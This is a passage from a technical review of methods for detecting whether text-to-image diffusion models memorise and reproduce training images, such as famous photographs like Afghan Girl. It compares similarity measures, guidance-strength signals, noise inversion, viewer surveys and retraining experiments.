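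Since more than half of the method's detections were correct, it raised fewer than 109 false alarms among roughly 350,000 captions, a rate of at most about 0.03 per cent. No test based on average CLIP similarity has come close to that rate. But the method is suited to copies that are frequent and nearly exact. If 4 per cent of seeds produce a copy, a set of 500 images will almost certainly contain at least ten copies. The chance falls to about 54 per cent if 2 per cent of seeds produce a copy, and to 3 per cent if 1 per cent do.

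The captions also came from the most duplicated training images, so the share the model memorised does not apply to its training data as a whole. With Google's Imagen, the same procedure found 23 memorised images among the 1,000 most duplicated. Nasr and colleagues interpret this as a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. They are probably right, but part of the gap may arise because they tested only the 1,000 most duplicated images for Imagen and the top 350,000 for Stable Diffusion.

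### How often repeated output is a correct signal

Wen and colleagues tested the inference on a mixture of memorised and ordinary prompts. The 500 memorised prompts came from Webster's work on Stable Diffusion 1, and all produced images with an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to a training image. The other 2,000 were split equally between LAION captions, captions of everyday scenes, prompts written by users and random strings of characters. For each prompt, they measured *density*, or how close the generated images are to each other.

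They measured closeness with the tile-by-tile pixel distance of Nasr and colleagues and, separately, with the similarity of SSCD embeddings. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen memorised prompt has a higher density than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table also shows how many memorised prompts each measure detected when the threshold wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the ordinary prompts.

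| Images per prompt | SSCD: AUC | SSCD: memorised prompts found | Pixel distance: AUC | Pixel distance: memorised prompts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.878 | 52.5% | 0.659 | 28.8% |
| 16 | 0.934 | 52.3% | 0.676 | 27.1% |
| 32 | 0.940 | 53.0% | 0.681 | 26.6% |

SSCD detected memorised prompts much better than pixel distance, probably because many memorised prompts produce partial copies, in which colours or whole regions change from seed to seed. Such images are far apart in pixel distance. Generating more images per prompt improved the AUC, but at the strict threshold, using 32 images detected hardly any more memorised prompts than using four. Nearly half the memorised prompts produced images no more alike than those from the most uniform ordinary prompts.

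After ten of the 50 denoising steps, SSCD density had an AUC of about 0.4, which means ordinary prompts tended to have the denser images. Images from ordinary prompts are usually still blurred at that stage, and SSCD probably gives blurred images similar embeddings. Pixel distance had an AUC of about 0.66 after ten steps, nearly the same as at the end.

A positive result is more reliable when memorised prompts are more common. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were memorised, SSCD density would flag about 53 of them, along with 99 of the 9,900 ordinary prompts, so 53 of the 152 flags, or about 35 per cent, would be correct. If 10 per cent of the prompts were memorised, about 85 per cent of the flags would be correct. At the rate Nasr and colleagues found, about 3 in 10,000, less than 2 per cent would be.

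Famous photographs are more likely than most images to be memorised, but nobody knows how much more likely. The results may also be too favourable, because Wen and colleagues used clear cases of memorisation. But some of their false positives may be true positives. They assumed the model had memorised none of the ordinary prompts, even though 500 came from LAION, the source of its training data. Random strings might also produce default images, as they often do in Midjourney.

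### When only one model gives uniform images

A second model can help separate the effect of a prompt from the effect of training. In *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure in-group similarity with a different encoder, SSCD, by averaging the similarity between images from different seeds. They call the generation *collapsed* if this average exceeds a threshold. They aimed to recognise stolen models by the prompts on which they collapse.

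One experiment ran two sets of prompts on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2.1. One set was selected because its prompts collapse on 1.4, and the other because its prompts collapse on 2.1. Each set gave much more uniform images on the model it was selected for. The prompts were the same on both models, so specific wording cannot fully explain the uniformity.

In a more controlled experiment, they trained four small models on the same pictures, and the models differed only in the random numbers used in training. In each model's training, the same 500 pictures appeared about ten times as often as the rest. The inputs that produced the least varied images on one model still produced clearly more varied images on the other three. Chance can therefore partly determine which images a model repeats.

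If one model produces uniform images when prompted for a famous photograph and another produces varied ones, this suggests that the cause lies in the first model. If both produce uniform images, the prompt may be the cause, but both models could also have memorised the same widely circulated picture. The comparison is most useful when control prompts show that the two models normally vary their images about equally.

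Huang and colleagues also caused collapse without targeting a training image. They adjusted a prompt's text embedding to make partly denoised images from different starting noise as similar as possible, whatever those images showed. This worked even on Stable Diffusion 3, whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. The adjustment might sometimes produce a memorised image, but it does not have to. Uniform output alone therefore does not establish that the repeated picture comes from the training data.

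### Faces that stay the same across seeds

In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether high similarity among the images a model generates for a name reveals that it has learned that person's face. They collected the names and photographs of 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia, from the very famous to the obscure. For each name, they invented a similar one as a control, such as Jolie Fuster for Jodie Foster. They generated four images per name with each of four models: Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), its distilled version SDXL-Turbo, Flux Dev and the distilled Flux Schnell.

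They compared the faces with ArcFace, an encoder trained to recognise people. *Reference similarity*, the average similarity between the real face and the generated ones, has the same formula as icon similarity. Their measure of variety, *dispersion*, is the average squared distance of the embeddings from their centre m:

δ = (1/k) · Σᵢ |eᵢ − m|²

Here k is the number of images and eᵢ is the embedding of image i, scaled to length 1. Multiplying out the square gives δ = 1 − |m|². Earlier, the length of the centre turned out to depend only on the number of images and their in-group similarity T, with |m|² = [1 + (k − 1) · T] / k. Therefore

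δ = ((k − 1) / k) · (1 − T)

Dispersion is a rescaled measure of in-group similarity that falls as similarity rises. On SDXL, the altered names had an average dispersion of 0.58 with four images, which corresponds to an in-group similarity of about 0.23. ArcFace gives such low similarities because it separates different people, whereas CLIP would give a high score to almost any two portraits.

Reference similarity varies from name to name. The next table shows how much of this variation Alper and colleagues could predict for names they had not used to fit the prediction. *Centre similarity* is the similarity between the centre of one name's images and the nearest centre of another name's images.

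| Model | Dispersion alone | Dispersion and centre similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 55% | 58% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 29% | 44% |
| Flux Dev | 22% | 35% |
| Flux Schnell | 14% | 33% |

With SDXL, a face that stayed the same across seeds was usually a better likeness of the real person. With Flux Schnell, dispersion across seeds was a poor guide to likeness. Alper and colleagues suggest that distilled models and models tuned for attractive images produce less varied output in general. If a model generates a consistent face for nearly every name, consistency is weak evidence that it can reproduce that person's likeness. For the actress Casey Wilson, both Flux models generated faces that did not resemble her, while the SDXL models came much closer.

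Centre similarity helps because the faces a model generates for one unknown name tend to resemble those it generates for other unknown names, much as default images recur across prompts. Adding this measure made the largest difference for Flux Schnell. The same check would work for photographs, by comparing the centre of the images for "Migrant Mother" with the centres for many other titles and controls.

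Part of the result for dispersion follows from the formulas, because reference similarity, like icon similarity, rises when a group becomes tighter, even if its centre is no closer to the real face. The 55 per cent for SDXL therefore probably overstates how well dispersion predicts whether the model produces the right face.

Comparing real names with altered ones avoids this problem. Using both measures, Alper and colleagues could tell the two apart 79 per cent of the time with SDXL and 72 to 75 per cent with the other models, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. For the more famous half of the names, this rose to 90 per cent for SDXL and 78 to 83 per cent for the others.

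They also asked people to compare real and generated faces for 100 of the names. Reference similarity correlated with these ratings at 0.56, but the agreement was weaker for women than for men and much weaker for Black and Asian people than for white people.

These results concern people rather than photographs, so low dispersion for "Che Guevara" would be evidence that a model has learned his face, but not that it has stored Korda's portrait.

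For both tests, researchers should remove black images before computing in-group similarity. Four black images have a dispersion of zero, which would look like perfect memorisation. Alper and colleagues' software replaced an image with a black one if it found no face, so they excluded a name if this happened to any of its images. The standard safety filter for early Stable Diffusion models also returns a black image when it blocks a picture, and it could well block images for *Accidental Napalm*.

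### Copies that an average hides

An average can also be low when the model does copy. Suppose 10 of 50 images are identical copies of a photograph, and all other pairs of images have a similarity of 0.70. The ten copies form 45 of the 1,225 pairs, so the in-group similarity is

(45 × 1 + 1,180 × 0.70) / 1,225 = 0.711

A fifth of the images are copies, but the average similarity has risen by only 0.011. Differences in wording between ordinary prompts could easily have a larger effect. The rise is small because a pair counts as identical only if both its images are copies. If a share f of the images are copies, roughly f² of the pairs are identical, or about 4 per cent when f is one-fifth.

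Icon similarity is more sensitive to occasional copies. If the other 40 images had a similarity of 0.65 to the photograph, the ten copies would raise the average from 0.65 to 0.72. But researchers can use this measure only if they already know which photograph the model is copying.

Occasional copies do occur in practice. Majhi and Bagchi examined nine images that a simple rule classed as memorised because at least one output was very similar to them, although their median scores were too low to stand out. Typically, only about 7 per cent of the outputs were close copies. In a group of 50 outputs, that would be three or four copies. Four copies form six pairs and would raise an in-group similarity of 0.70 by less than 0.002.

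Copies of small details are harder still to detect. Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *JaRS*, pasted a watermark into 7,000 of 70,000 photographs of faces and trained a model on them. The watermark appeared in about 4.5 per cent of the 12,000 images they generated and covered only 4 per cent of each image's area, so it would hardly affect the average similarity between whole images.

A better approach is to plot the similarities of all 1,225 pairs. The same average of 0.71 can come from very different groups:

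- All pairs score close to 0.71, which suggests a shared subject without repetition.
- Most pairs score 0.70 and 45 score nearly 1, as in the example with ten copies.
- The images form two sets of 25, with similarities of 0.90 within each set and 0.53 between them. A title with two meanings could cause this, as could a prompt with two default images.

The plot should show both CLIP and SSCD similarities, because a peak near 0.9 is much more likely to consist of repeated pictures if it appears in the SSCD similarities.

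The researcher can then link all pairs above an SSCD threshold and report the size of the largest clique. A minimum clique size of ten is too strict for 50 images, because at least a fifth of them would have to be copies. Smaller cliques may be meaningful, but the researcher has to use control prompts to measure how often cliques of three, four or five occur without memorisation. Comparing images tile by tile helps detect template copies, which repeat one region and change the rest. If the top-left tiles are nearly identical across seeds and the others vary, the model may be repeating a detail there, although a plain sky would have the same effect.

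Controls are also necessary for judging the average itself. Huang and colleagues compare their scores with those of 50 ordinary prompts, using the statistic

t = (s − μ) / (σ · √(1 + 1/N))

Here s is the in-group similarity being tested, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the ordinary prompts, and N is the number of those prompts. Suppose 50 ordinary prompts average 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and a famous photograph's title scores 0.90. Then t is about 2, and an ordinary prompt would score at least this high about 3 per cent of the time. With 26 photographs, one such result could easily occur by chance.

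Each control score must come from the images for a single prompt. When Majhi and Bagchi built artificial control groups by mixing images from many captions, the groups' median scores varied only a third as much as those of real groups. This made ordinary results look exceptional, and the number of images classed as memorised rose from 36 to 47. Adding control prompts is therefore more useful than adding images for each prompt.

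If a group contains an unusually large clique, the next step is to compare the clique's most central image with the famous photograph, images from unrelated prompts and the training data. High SSCD similarity to the photograph, along with matching details that the prompt did not mention, would be good evidence of copying. If the image matches no known picture, the model may have memorised one that the search missed, or it may keep producing much the same image without having copied it.

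## Checking the result with viewers, training data and model internals

Even with a good encoder and control prompts, similarity scores don't show whether a person would see the famous photograph in a generated image, whether the photograph influenced that image, or whether a different prompt could make the model copy it. To find out, researchers can survey viewers, estimate the influence of training images or take measurements inside the model. The only direct test of the photograph's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is rarely possible.

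### Asking viewers

Van Noord and Garcia surveyed eight volunteers who had not seen the generated images before. For each of the 26 photographs, the survey included one randomly picked image that Stable Diffusion 3.5 had generated from the photograph's name and one it had generated from the description, 52 in total. For each image, the volunteers chose the historical event it represented from a list of five, picked a theme such as war or protest, and said whether they knew the picture it was based on. Anyone who said yes had to name or describe the original.

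Viewers said they recognised the original in 13 per cent of cases with names and 26 per cent with descriptions. They chose the right event in 47 per cent of cases with names and 65 per cent with descriptions. Guessing would have been right in 20 per cent.

Recognising the event is much weaker evidence of reproduction than recognising the photograph. Nobody recognised James Nachtwey's picture of a survivor of a Hutu death camp, but 86 per cent of viewers chose the right event for the image generated from its description. The description mentions machetes and the Rwandan genocide, so the model could illustrate the event without having learned the photograph.

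The wrong answers also made some images harder to match to the right event than others. A language model that accepts images proposed these answers based on each generated image, and two of the four had to be plausible. A misleading image therefore came with wrong answers that fit it. This may be why nobody chose the right event for either *Migrant Mother* image, which is worse than guessing.

Recognition varied widely between photographs. Viewers recognised *A Man on the Moon* most often, at 86 per cent when the prompt named the photograph and 71 per cent when it described it. For *V-J Day in Times Square*, recognition rose from zero with the name to 83 per cent with the description, which included the picture's most famous feature, a sailor kissing a woman.

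Nobody recognised six of the photographs from either prompt:

- *Migrant Mother*
- *Falling Soldier*
- Khaldei's flag over the Reichstag
- the assassination of Inejiro Asanuma
- *Allende's Last Stand*
- Nachtwey's photograph from Rwanda

Rosenthal's flag on Iwo Jima reached 43 per cent with both prompts, although it shows much the same kind of scene as Khaldei's.

These figures are very uncertain. The percentages for single images are all multiples of a sixth or a seventh, so each image seems to have received only six or seven answers. If none of seven viewers recognises an image, the share of similar viewers who would recognise it could still be as high as about 35 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. One image is also weak evidence about the other 49 from the same prompt. If a fifth of the 50 were copies, a randomly chosen image would have an 80 per cent chance of not being one.

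The viewers were all aged 25 to 30. Four were from China, two from the Netherlands and two from the Philippines and the US. None of the published questions asked whether they knew the original photographs, so the zero for *Allende's Last Stand* may mean that the viewers didn't know the photograph, not that the model failed to reproduce it. There were also four cases in which a viewer claimed to recognise an image but described the wrong original.

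In a second survey, the viewers saw each generated image beside the photograph and rated how similar the two were in composition, colour, emotional impact and other respects. Ratings for these three tended to be very high or very low. *Burning Monk* scored low on all three because the model showed the monk in colour, left out the crowd, and had the fire surrounding him rather than consuming him. Ratings of composition come closest to a test of copying, but viewers who don't know the prompt can't tell whether the composition came from it.

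A larger survey could fix several of these problems. It could tell viewers to judge by concrete details such as poses and layout rather than theme, as De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic told their 300 participants. It should also include images from control prompts, because a recognition rate of 26 per cent means very little if 20 per cent of viewers claim to see *Migrant Mother* in pictures of other farm families. At the end, it should ask viewers whether they knew the originals.

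### Estimating the influence of training images

Viewers can report a likeness, but they can't know where the model got it. Data attribution is meant to estimate how much each training image influenced an output. Van Noord and Garcia used a detector that Wang and colleagues published in 2023. Wang and colleagues trained it on variants they had generated from particular images, so they knew which image had influenced each variant. For each image in a database, the detector estimates the probability that it influenced a new output.

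Van Noord and Garcia added the 26 photographs to the database, which held about a million images, some sampled at random from LAION-400M and some generated from known sources. They ran the detector on the 50 images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 had generated for each prompt, averaged the scores, and counted a photograph as influential if its average reached 1 per cent. Eighteen photographs reached that threshold when the prompts used descriptions, compared with eight for each of the other wordings. Of those 18, 11 scored below 10 per cent. Seven photographs, including *Burning Monk* and *Saigon Execution*, did not reach 1 per cent with any wording.

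These scores don't independently confirm the CLIP results. The detector seems to respond to subject matter, as the results for *Vulture and the Little Girl* suggested, and so does CLIP. A closer match in subject could explain why both scores rose with descriptions. The detector also receives only images, so an identical picture painted by hand would get the same score.

The makeup of the database may also have raised the scores. A sample of at most a million images contains no more than about one in 400 of the images in LAION-400M. If LAION-400M held 400 other pictures of the flag on Iwo Jima, the database would contain about one of them, but it was certain to contain Rosenthal's. The detector may then have ranked his photograph first because the database had so few other pictures of the event. Adding many more, such as frames from Genaust's film, would show whether Rosenthal's still ranked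 first.

Other features of the method could also lower the scores. The search for *Vulture and the Little Girl* returned the photograph twice, because LAION-400M already contained a copy, and the study reports only the higher score. If copies split the probability, the scores of the most widely repeated photographs fall the most. The detector also learned from images with one dominant source, whereas a model trained on billions of images may combine small influences from thousands of them.

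The survey and the attribution analysis often disagree about the same photograph, as these results for description prompts show:

| Photograph | Influence score | Viewers who recognised it | Viewers who chose the right event |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V-J Day in Times Square* | 2.3 | 83% | 100% |
| *Tank Man* | 3.0 | 71% | 100% |
| *Hijacked Airplane* | 32.7 | 57% | 100% |
| *Alan Kurdi* | below 1 | 33% | 100% |
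| *Hindenburg Disaster* | 32.8 | 14% | 86% |

Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, because the influence scores average 50 images and the survey used one. But people may also respond to a distinctive pose, such as the sailor's kiss, while the detector responds to a subject that many other pictures show, such as an airship in flames.

Wang and colleagues published a method in 2024 that makes the model unlearn a generated image, then checks which training images the model has unlearned along with it. Because the result depends on the model's weights, it would add more to the embedding evidence than a detector that only compares pictures.

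### Measuring how strongly the prompt steers the model

With an open model, researchers can also take measurements during generation. Wen and colleagues measure how far apart the two noise predictions used for guidance are, the one with the prompt and the one without it:

d = (1/T) · Σₜ |ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)|

This is the length of the difference in the guidance formula, averaged over T steps. It is larger for memorised prompts because they push every starting point towards the same picture.

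On the same test set, again with 1 per cent false alarms, this measure found 76 per cent of the memorised prompts using one image per prompt and only the first generation step. With four images and the first ten steps, it found 98 per cent, compared with at most 53 per cent for the similarity of the finished images.

The measure requires neither the original photograph nor the training data. Researchers can also find which words in the prompt matter by calculating how sensitive d is to each word's embedding. In Wen and colleagues' examples, changing the two most influential words greatly weakened the copying, while changing other words, even an artist's name, did not. But the measure does not identify the copied picture, so a high value for "Migrant Mother" could come from a memorised book cover rather than the original photograph.

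A low value is also ambiguous, as Kim and colleagues show with an idealised model. Suppose the prompt raises the initial probability of the photograph from 0.1 to 50 per cent, and the predictions with and without the prompt are then updated using the same partly denoised image. If that image favours the photograph over other pictures by about 32 to 1, the probabilities become 97 per cent with the prompt and 3 per cent without it, which is the widest possible gap. If it favours the photograph by a million to one, both probabilities are close to 100 per cent. If it favours other pictures by a thousand to one, both are close to zero. The gap is about 0.1 percentage points in both of these last two cases, but the model is reproducing the photograph only in the first.

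### How well these signals hold up

Several papers from 2026 retest the same signal, with mixed results. In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare it with their own detector, which checks whether the image changes by an unusual amount from one step to the next. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) tests it on Stable Diffusion 2. Joo and colleagues use it to decide which prompts need measures against copying. The table shows how many memorised prompts the signal found in each test when it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary prompts.

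| Test | Model | Steps used | Memorised prompts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, one image | Stable Diffusion 1 | First | 76% |
| Huang and colleagues, *Broken Memories*, one image | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | First three | 92% |
| Joo and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | First | 52% |
| *Thermodynamic Singularity* | Stable Diffusion 2 | First | 82% |
| *Thermodynamic Singularity* | Stable Diffusion 2 | Last | 97% |

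The ordinary prompts may explain part of the spread, because they determine the threshold. If some of them steer the model strongly, the threshold has to rise and the test misses more copies. Anyone testing famous photographs should therefore set the threshold with control prompts of the same length and kind as the prompts for the photographs.

Joo and colleagues' result is the most worrying. Even when they allowed 5 per cent false alarms, the signal flagged only 289 of 500 memorised prompts. Mislabelled prompts do not explain the misses, because the signal still flagged only about 55 per cent of the prompts whose images had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training image.

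They also showed that the size of the prompt's effect is mostly a symptom of copying. They reduced the average SSCD similarity from 0.55 to 0.35 by changing how the network distributes its attention over the words of the prompt. This changed both the size and the direction of the prompt's effect. When they restored the original size and kept the new direction, the similarity was still low, at 0.34. When they changed only the size, the similarity never fell below 0.50.

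A signal can have a high AUC and still miss nearly all memorised prompts when few false alarms are allowed. In the Stable Diffusion 2 test, a competing signal based on the curvature of the model's probability landscape had an AUC of 0.90 at the last step. But with false alarms limited to 1 per cent, it found only 0.1 per cent of memorised prompts, presumably because a few ordinary prompts had the highest values.

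Most of these tests also take their examples from the same source. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026), for instance, uses the same lists of Webster's prompts as Joo and colleagues. The Stable Diffusion 2 test labels prompts as memorised by type, without checking that each one produces a copy. High detection rates therefore show that the signals work on prompts like those already found, many of which come from online shops. No one has published such a test for the titles of the 26 photographs.

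### Searching for inputs that reproduce the photograph

All of these signals depend on the prompt, so they can miss a photograph that the model would reproduce from a different prompt. Ma and colleagues instead start from the photograph and search for starting noise that makes the model generate it. If necessary, they also search for a prompt.

A single lucky noise sample would prove little, because a flexible model can produce many pictures from specially constructed noise. Ma and colleagues therefore look for a whole range of noise values, described by a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each value i. Sampled images from this range must match the photograph, judged by the distance between SSCD embeddings. The score measures how much the range differs from the noise the model normally starts with:

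score = ½ · Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ² − 1)

Normal noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a value that needs no adjustment adds nothing to the score, while one that needs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.82. A low score means that almost any ordinary noise produces the photograph, which indicates strong memorisation. If the search fails, the score is infinite.

The search tries to match the photograph while keeping the noise normal. The software gives more weight to the match when progress stalls, then gradually shifts weight back to keeping the noise normal as the match improves. Without this adjustment, the search either failed on most images or found noise that was more unusual than necessary, which made the images look less memorised than they were.

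Ma and colleagues tested the measure on 76 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to copy and 50 ordinary ones. When they supplied the training captions, both this measure and the one from Wen and colleagues separated the two groups perfectly. When they instead used prompts found by the measure itself, it detected 64 of the 76 copied images (84 per cent) at a limit of 1 per cent false alarms. Because there were only 50 ordinary images, that limit allowed no false alarms.

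They suggest that the lower figure may partly reflect hidden memorisation, because a model that doesn't reproduce an image from its own caption might still do so easily from another prompt. This is plausible, but the same result would appear if the search sometimes failed. Assuming that suitable noise follows a bell curve is also a simplification, and Ma and colleagues saw many signs that the true pattern is more complicated.

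Title prompts are a weak test of whether a model reproduces a famous photograph because the results depend on wording. The measure reduces this dependence, but it cannot show that the photograph was in the training data. In an experiment with faces, some pictures outside the training data scored as more memorised than some in it. A plain portrait may score high simply because it is easy to generate, so a score for *Guerrillero Heroico* would need to be compared with scores for little-known portraits with similar lighting and framing.

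### Training with and without the photograph

The most direct test of cause is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the photograph. The researcher runs the same prompts and seeds on both and computes

C = S(trained with the photograph) − S(trained without it)

where S is the average similarity to the photograph. The prompt, the encoder's baseline and all other pictures of the event are the same for both models, so none of them can produce a consistent difference. Control prompts can only approximate this comparison, because no ordinary photograph matches *Migrant Mother* in everything except fame.

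The researcher should compare averages across several models of each kind, rather than a single pair, because the random numbers used in training can also change which pictures a model repeats.

Retraining a text-to-image model for every image is very expensive when the training set contains billions of images, and van Noord and Garcia consider it infeasible. Outsiders can't do it when the training data is secret. Grouping the photographs would require fewer training runs. One model's training data could include a random 13 of the 26 photographs and a second model's the other 13, so that each photograph is in only one model's training data. Repeating this with new random halves would average out the differences between training runs.

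The researcher must also decide what counts as the photograph. Removing a single file would change little if a thousand copies remained. Removing every copy and crop of Rosenthal's picture would test the influence of the photograph itself, while also removing pictures of the stamp, the memorial and the parodies would test the influence of the image in all its forms. If only the copies and crops were removed, a value of C near zero could mean that the model had learned the same composition from pictures of the memorial.

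Ma and colleagues tested an existing measure that compares the probability a model gives an image when trained with and without that image. On a model trained on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, the measure did worse than guessing at identifying copied images. Duplicates in CIFAR-10 may help explain this surprising result, since leaving out one copy of an image has little effect if others stay in. Ma and colleagues give the more general reason that such differences in probability are not comparable between images. The comparison should therefore use similarity between finished images, as C does.

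Smaller experiments can at least show how repetition affects memorisation. Ma and colleagues trained models on collections of 2,500 and 6,000 photographs of faces, repeating a tenth of the pictures 5, 10, 15 or 20 times. More repetition led to stronger memorisation, and there was less memorisation with the larger collection. They also found less memorisation in CIFAR-10 models after removing duplicates. Ma and colleagues changed the training data themselves, whereas De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic measured correlations between training data and recognition. But the collections were small, so the results don't show how many copies of *Afghan Girl* would need to be in the training data for a model the size of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to memorise it.

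### Following *Afghan Girl* through the evidence

Steve McCurry's 1984 portrait is a good test case because the evidence is mixed and covers more than one model. The photograph is in LAION-5B, although filtering may have removed copies before training.

With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the influence score was much higher for the title, "Afghan girl", than for the longer descriptive prompt. The title seems to work as a label for the photograph, but it also describes the subject better than the longer prompt, which leaves out the word "girl". A detector that responds to subject matter would produce the same difference in scores even if the model had never been trained on McCurry's photograph.

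The survey's recognition rates of 50 per cent for the title and 29 per cent for the description probably represent three of six people and two of seven, a difference of about one viewer. Everyone identified the historical setting in both images, but the word "Afghan" may have been enough to produce that setting.

The missing green eyes are more informative because the title does not mention eye colour, so green eyes would have been good evidence of copying. Their absence suggests that the model learned the general look of the portrait without its most famous detail. Nobody has published SSCD scores, the strength of the prompt's effect or an inversion score for this photograph, and the CLIP averages cover all 26 photographs.

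The evidence on Midjourney is more suggestive. Wen and colleagues report that the company banned prompts containing "Afghan" because the model produced images reminiscent of the photograph, and that the ban did not stop all such images. The close matches in Karla Ortiz's Senate testimony and PetaPixel's test are selected examples, and much of the likeness in PetaPixel's test came from its detailed prompt. But the ban itself suggests more than a vague resemblance, which would give a company little reason to block a word.

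Stable Diffusion 3.5 has probably learned to link "Afghan girl" to a portrait in the style of McCurry's, but the evidence does not show that it memorised the photograph. Midjourney probably did retain enough of the photograph to produce close copies at one time, though nobody has measured how often. A single image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 could change the conclusion about that model if it was generated from the title alone, showed the green eyes and the holes in the girl's shawl, and had an SSCD score well above those of the controls.
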